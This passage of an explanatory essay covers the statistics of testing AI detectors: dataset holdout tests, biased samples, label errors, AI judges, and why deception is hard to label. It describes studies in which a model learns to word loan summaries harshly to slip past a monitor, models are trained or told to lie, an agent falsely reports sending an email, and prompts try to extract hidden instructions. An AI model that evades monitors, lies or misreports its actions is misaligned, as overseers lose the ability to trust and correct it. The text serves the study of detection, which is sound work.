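Adding sources has a clearer benefit for the test set. Suppose a researcher could test the Llama probe on 68 unseen datasets of 100 prompts each, and accuracy varied as much between them as it does between the 17. The interval for mean accuracy would extend about 4 points either way, half as far as before, with only 6,800 prompts instead of 105,000. The prediction interval for one new dataset would hardly change, still extending more than 30 points either way, because testing on more datasets improves the estimates of the average and the spread but doesn't reduce the spread itself.

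### Limits of leave-one-dataset-out tests

A leave-one-dataset-out test is easier when the datasets are more alike. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, share a method of construction, so leaving out one of them is an easy test. Datasets can also share examples. Fomin found that 10.5% of the benchmark consisted of exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts. Some prompts in a left-out dataset may therefore have been in the training data as part of another dataset, which would make the false positive rates look too low.

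It also matters which data researchers leave out of training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) evaluates a detector of prompts that try to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. Each round of the test left one family of attacks out of training, and the detector caught 99.98% of these unseen attacks on average, with no false positives. But the harmless training and test prompts came from a single pool. Each round had about 1,000 harmless test prompts, so by the rule of three the false positive rate on prompts from that pool is probably below 0.3%. The test provides no evidence about harmless prompts from other sources. The detector might even have learned to recognise the pool and flag everything else, which would also make it look good at catching new attacks.

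Researchers reintroduce selection inflation when they use these tests to choose between detectors. In the comparison of four language models, Fomin chose the layer by its accuracy in the leave-one-dataset-out test, so those scores are probably slightly too high and the true gaps slightly larger than reported.

The test can also underestimate performance, because it gives the detector no examples from the new source, while a company could label a few hundred of its own conversations and add them to the training data. Fomin notes that the result may be too high or too low if the datasets are unlike real traffic, and that the test doesn't measure performance against attackers who adapt to the detector.

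### The error of a large unrepresentative sample

A company could avoid other people's datasets by testing a detector on its own traffic, but a large sample of that traffic can also mislead if it is not random. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error. Suppose the company has N replies and labels n of them. Each reply has a value, such as 1 if the detector is right and 0 if it is wrong, with standard deviation σ across all N replies. Let r be the correlation across all N replies between this value and being in the sample (1 if the reply is in it, 0 if not). Then

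sample mean − population mean = r × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

To derive the formula above, let f be the share of all replies that are in the sample, n/N. The sample mean differs from the population mean by the covariance between value and inclusion, divided by f. That covariance is r times the two standard deviations, which are σ for the value and √(f(1 − f)) for inclusion. Dividing by f gives r × σ × √((1 − f)/f).

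Suppose the company has 100 million replies, labels one million, and has a detector that is right on 80% of all replies, so that σ is 0.4. If r is only 0.01, the error is 0.01 × √99 × 0.4, or about 4 points, so the company measures an accuracy of 84%. The usual 95% interval around that figure extends less than 0.1 points either way. A random sample of about 100 replies would typically give an error of about the same size.

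A small difference in sampling rates can produce a correlation of 0.01. In this example, the sample would include 1.05% of the replies the detector gets right and 0.80% of those it gets wrong. This could happen if the people labelling the replies skip confusing conversations, which are also hard for the detector.

Labelling ten million replies in the same way would reduce the error to 1.2 points if r stayed the same. But the usual interval would shrink almost as fast, so the true accuracy would still be about 95 standard errors from the measured one. Meng warns that more data can make us more confident in a wrong estimate in this way.

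Meng applied the formula to surveys before the 2016 US presidential election, where the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in the survey was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. A sample that includes nearly the whole population is still accurate, because few people are left out whose answers could differ. But *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, explains that even a small bias is very hard to overcome with a large sample that falls well short of the whole population.

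The company can't calculate r from its sample, because r depends on how the detector performs on the replies left out of the sample. The formula also doesn't directly give the error of a benchmark built from public datasets, since those examples aren't part of the company's traffic.

Random sampling avoids the problem, because r is then zero on average and very close to zero in a large population. With 400 random replies, the interval for an accuracy of 80% would extend about 4 points either way. If lies are rare, the same sample would give a useful estimate of the false positive rate, but not of the share of lies the detector catches. If one reply in 10,000 is a lie, the sample has a 96% chance of including none.

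## Labelling errors that more examples do not reduce

A random sample of a company's own traffic still gives a wrong score if the labels are wrong. Random error comes from which examples happen to be sampled, and it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. Systematic error is the error that would remain with unlimited examples labelled the same way. Labelling mistakes cause systematic error even when they occur at random.

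Suppose a detector has a true accuracy of a, and each yes-or-no label has a chance e of being wrong, regardless of whether the detector is right about that example. The detector's decision matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 5% of a test set's labels are wrong, a perfect detector scores 95%. A detector with a true accuracy of 90% scores 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 86%. The 95% confidence interval extends about 2 points either side of 86% with 1,000 examples and about 0.2 points with 100,000, so neither interval includes the true accuracy of 90%.

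A labelling error rate of 5% is realistic. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photos, the figure was 6%.

AUROC falls in a similar way. Let u be the share of examples labelled positive that are really negative, and v the share labelled negative that are really positive. If one example in a pair is mislabelled, the pair compares two examples of the same class, and the detector gets it "right" half the time. If both are mislabelled, the result is reversed. Adding up the cases gives

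measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − u − v) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

If u and v are both 5% and the mislabelled examples are typical of their true class, a true AUROC of 1 is measured as 0.95 and a true AUROC of 0.90 as 0.86.

Labelling errors distort low false positive rates the most. Suppose 1% of the prompts labelled harmless in a test are really attacks, and a detector flags 0.1% of truly harmless prompts and 90% of attacks. It will flag about 1% of the prompts labelled harmless, ten times its true false positive rate.

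### Detectors that share the labels' mistakes

The accuracy formula assumes that the detector is as accurate on mislabelled examples as on the rest. If it isn't, let c be its accuracy on the mislabelled examples alone. The test counts each correct decision on them as wrong and each wrong decision as correct, so

measured accuracy − true accuracy = e(1 − 2c).

The score is too low if the detector gets more than half of the mislabelled examples right, and too high if it gets fewer than half right.

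Suppose annotators mistake evasive honest replies for lies, which makes 5% of the labels wrong. A detector trained on the same annotators' labels learns to flag evasive replies. It is wrong about all of the mislabelled replies and 1% of the others in the test, so its true accuracy is 94%, but it scores 99% against the annotators' labels. A detector with a true accuracy of 97%, whose mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', scores 92.3%. A larger test set would make the worse detector's lead more statistically significant.

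Labelling errors especially affect an in-distribution reference because its training and test labels come from the same source. The measured ceiling can therefore be too high if the detector learns these errors, or too low if it doesn't.

Image classifiers have shown the same pattern. *Pervasive Label Errors* found that correcting the labels did not change model rankings on the full benchmarks. But rankings did change when the researchers increased the share of previously mislabelled images and scored them with corrected labels, according to *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark for coding models. ResNet-18 then overtook ResNet-50, a larger network. The explanation was that larger models had learned more of the systematic mistakes in their training labels.

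Systematic labelling errors can also harm training more than random ones. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) corrupted 20% of a text classifier's 2,818 training labels. Random changes lowered its accuracy on held-out examples by 3.4 points, while changing each affected label to an easily confused alternative lowered it by 7.4 points. Each figure comes from one training run.

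A detector can make the same mistakes as the labels even if it wasn't trained on them. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluated methods for detecting hallucinations, which are false answers that a language model presents as fact. Earlier researchers had often labelled an answer as false if it shared too few words with a reference answer. With labels of that kind, a detector based on perplexity (how low a probability the model assigned to its own words) had an AUROC of 0.852 on a Mistral model's answers to real search questions. The AUROC was only 0.584 when GPT-4o mini judged the answers by their meaning instead.

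Length was part of the reason, because a long correct answer can have little overlap with a short reference, and many detectors' scores also depend on length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) compared eight such detectors using seven ways of labelling answers. Length alone did about as well as real detectors under word-overlap labels, but came last under labels from language models, which agreed better with people's judgements. The paper proved that when something such as length affects both label errors and detector scores, it distorts AUROC in a consistent direction. The paper calls AUROC "unbiased" when label errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, which is true only in the sense that no detector gains an advantage, because AUROC values still move towards 0.5.

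### Why labels for deception are doubtful

People can usually check whether an answer is factually wrong, but checking whether a model meant to deceive is much harder. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, who all worked at Google DeepMind, argue that researchers lack the reliably labelled examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception. They use "strategic deception" to mean a system's attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

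Smith and colleagues first distinguish strategy from habit. In one experiment they discuss, a model summarised loan applications and was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. The model may have planned to evade the monitor, or training may just have made harsh wording a habit. Smith and colleagues think habit is more likely, but the summaries would look the same either way, so a benchmark that labelled them deceptive might mark a detector wrong for correctly classifying them as not deceptive.

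Role-play causes a second problem. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. After an incident that nobody else knows about, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a story scene that described its rigid posture and steady voice before it assured the President that the documents were safe. MASK's rules would label this dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini was trying to deceive anyone, any more than a novelist is. They asked several models whether such prompts were likely in real use, and most judged them much less plausible than prompts from real applications, although the question itself may have biased the models towards doubting the prompts. Smith and colleagues have similar doubts about the insider-trading scenario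 that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used to test their probes.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, to see whether it would lie about its identity. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under most kinds of questioning, whereas it almost always dropped its MASK roles when asked to stop role-playing. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was a mistake and not a lie.

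They considered five ways around these problems. The table covers four.

| Proposal | Smith and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | Reasonable for current models, but it labels any deception the model doesn't write down as honest |
| Fine-tune a known belief into the model | This works only sometimes, and checking it requires the same uncertain evidence about beliefs |
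| Study deception that arises in real tasks | Actions are better evidence than words, but there are more alternative explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such tasks |
| Train on simple lies and hope the detector generalises | It might, but nobody can confirm this without reliable examples of strategic deception |

The fifth proposal, the strongest reply to their argument, is to detect statements that a model knows to be false, regardless of its intentions. Such statements are much easier to produce than strategic deception, and a detector of them would also catch strategic lies. Cooney and colleagues' benchmark of instructed lies works this way. They kept only trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then told it to lie about the answers.

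Smith and colleagues respond that whether a statement is a known falsehood still depends on what the model believes, so reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs cause the same labelling problems. Labelling known falsehoods still seems to work for simple factual questions, because a model that names the right capital city when asked normally probably still knows it when told to lie. The labels are less reliable for role-play, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, and for claims about a model's own goals, which are harder to check. A detector of false statements would also miss a model that misleads people with carefully chosen true statements.

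Even factual labels depend on an accurate answer key. Cooney and colleagues examined a dataset in which a model counts as lying if it answers a question about hazardous science correctly under neutral prompts, but wrongly when told that a correct answer would enable harm. A second model disagreed with the answer key for 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If all these labels were wrong, a perfect lie detector would have a balanced accuracy of only 76.5%. The true effect is probably smaller, because a model that changes its answer when told about the harm may be lying even if its neutral answer was incorrect. Cooney and colleagues say they are unsure how much the problem matters.

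### Proving a lie takes a form of lie detection

To include a lie in a benchmark, researchers have to show that the model believed the opposite of what it said. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because showing what a model believes is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore include only lies that at least one method can detect.

Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and researchers can verify 60 of them. A detector catches 90% of the verified lies but only 20% of the other 40, which are harder to detect. Its true positive rate on the benchmark is 90%, although it catches only 62 of the 100 lies. Collecting more lies with the same verification method would not change the 90%, because the sample would still leave out the harder lies.

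Cooney and colleagues encountered this problem in their experiment. The 13 models they trained to deny a hidden behaviour still mention it in their written reasoning. One type treats the user as a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but when asked the user's gender, it replies that it has no information. To verify the models' beliefs, the researchers discarded replies whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them.

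A language model that read this reasoning detected the lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, well above that of the detectors based on activations or answer probabilities. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of the lead to their filter, which kept the lies that a reader of the reasoning could catch. The filter would have excluded a model that lied without writing down its real belief.

The models with a hidden belief about gender also acted on it in unfamiliar tasks, in 60% of them for one base model and 78% for a newer one. This makes it less likely that they were acting on a mere reflex, but the test is still circular, because it selects beliefs that show in behaviour. Nobody knows whether lies that one method can expose are also easier for other methods to detect.

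The circularity matters most for claims about what a model believes. If a company only wants to catch harmful actions, researchers can label the actions directly. Cooney and colleagues accept that a detector could be useful for this even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying specifically.

### Labels from AI judges

Researchers increasingly use language models as judges to label large test sets, because people are slow and expensive. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured how much extra items can improve precision when AI judges score them. The study collected 350,000 judgments of answers from language models. Nine judges scored 42 systems on three public question sets, rating each answer three times from 0 to 5.

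With I items and J judges, the error variance of a system's score is

V₁/I + V₂/J + V₃/(I × J).

V₁ reflects systems doing unusually well or badly on particular items, V₂ reflects judges favouring particular systems, and V₃ covers everything else. Adding items shrinks the first and third terms but not the second. If the true scores of different systems have variance T, then with one judge and unlimited items the reliability of the scores can't exceed

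T/(T + V₂).

Reliability here means the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences between systems. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 points and one judge's preferences for particular systems have a standard deviation of 0.2. Reliability then cannot exceed 0.16/(0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8, however many answers the judge reads.

On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, Anand found a limit of 0.600 for one judge drawn from a pool of nine. Removing three of the nine, a weak model, an old one and a duplicate, raised the limit to 0.798. Reaching 0.8 with 30 questions took five of the six remaining judges. The limits on the other question sets were higher, between 0.829 and 0.929 for the current judges, so one judge can be enough there.

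The limit also depends on how researchers ask for a judgment. It rose to 0.986 when judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, although this estimate used only 11 systems. In these comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. More questions wouldn't remove that bias, but showing each pair in both orders balances it.

Anand's judges rated chatbots, but the same problem can affect detectors. If one judge labels a whole benchmark and mistakes hedged language for lying, detectors that react to hedging will score too high, whether the benchmark has 500 replies or 50,000. Santilli and colleagues warn that the risk is greater when the same language model serves as both judge and detector.

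Adding judges reduces the error only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so by the formula for effective sample size, nine judges were worth

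9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). In a simulation where judges with the same error rates voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

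Using judges from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was 0.389 between judges from different families and about 0.436 between judges from the same family, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different families. Asking judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

### Ways to reduce labelling error

Researchers can estimate labelling error by carefully relabelling a random part of the test set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such an audit to correct scores based on an AI judge's labels. Let p be the measured accuracy, q₁ the share of correct decisions that the labels count as correct, and q₀ the share of wrong decisions that they count as wrong. Then

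true accuracy = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For the detector that scored 86% with 5% wrong labels, q₀ and q₁ are both 0.95, and the formula gives 0.81/0.90, the true 90%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the same q₀ and q₁ for every system without justification. For the detector that learned to flag evasive replies, setting both to 0.95 would correct its score of 99% to an impossible 104%. Its own q₁ is 1 and its q₀ is only 1/6, because the labels count five of every six mistakes as correct. These values give the true score of 94%, but they make the correction's denominator so small that any error in p is multiplied by six.

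A simpler correction makes no assumption about the pattern of mistakes. Researchers calculate how much relabelling changes the detector's accuracy on the audited examples, then add that change to its score on the full set. Suppose the detector that scored 86% was tested on 10,000 labelled examples, and researchers audit 400 of them. The corrected accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points, compared with 1.5 points from the 400 audited examples alone. Most of the uncertainty in the corrected accuracy comes from the audit, so more unaudited labels would do little to reduce it. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that no such correction can more than halve the number of reliable labels needed when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

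An audit corrects the overall score more easily than the individual labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* found that, when the judge was weak, a labelled subset improved the estimated share of positives but not the classification of single items. The auditors must also be able to recognise the mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that AI judges missed almost all the label errors that a human annotator found in ImageNet-A, a set of photos difficult for image classifiers. A human auditor may do no better with deception, since rereading a transcript often can't settle what the model believed.

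Judges are most useful together when their errors are weakly correlated. Researchers can measure this correlation on the audited examples instead of inferring it from which companies made the judges. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation would raise the value of nine judges from 2.2 independent votes to 3.5. Panels that combine language models with people or automatic checks may achieve this, but Kohli did not test them.

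Labels established by construction don't require judges. Researchers who generate a text with a language model or plant an instruction in a web page already know its origin. For lies, the closest equivalent is a task with a record of what happened. An agent in a simulated app may report that it sent an email when the log shows that it didn't. The log proves that the report is false, but not that the agent knew it was false. Smith and colleagues also suggest studying agents, because an agent's actions can contradict its words, while a chatbot that only talks leaves less evidence of what it believes.
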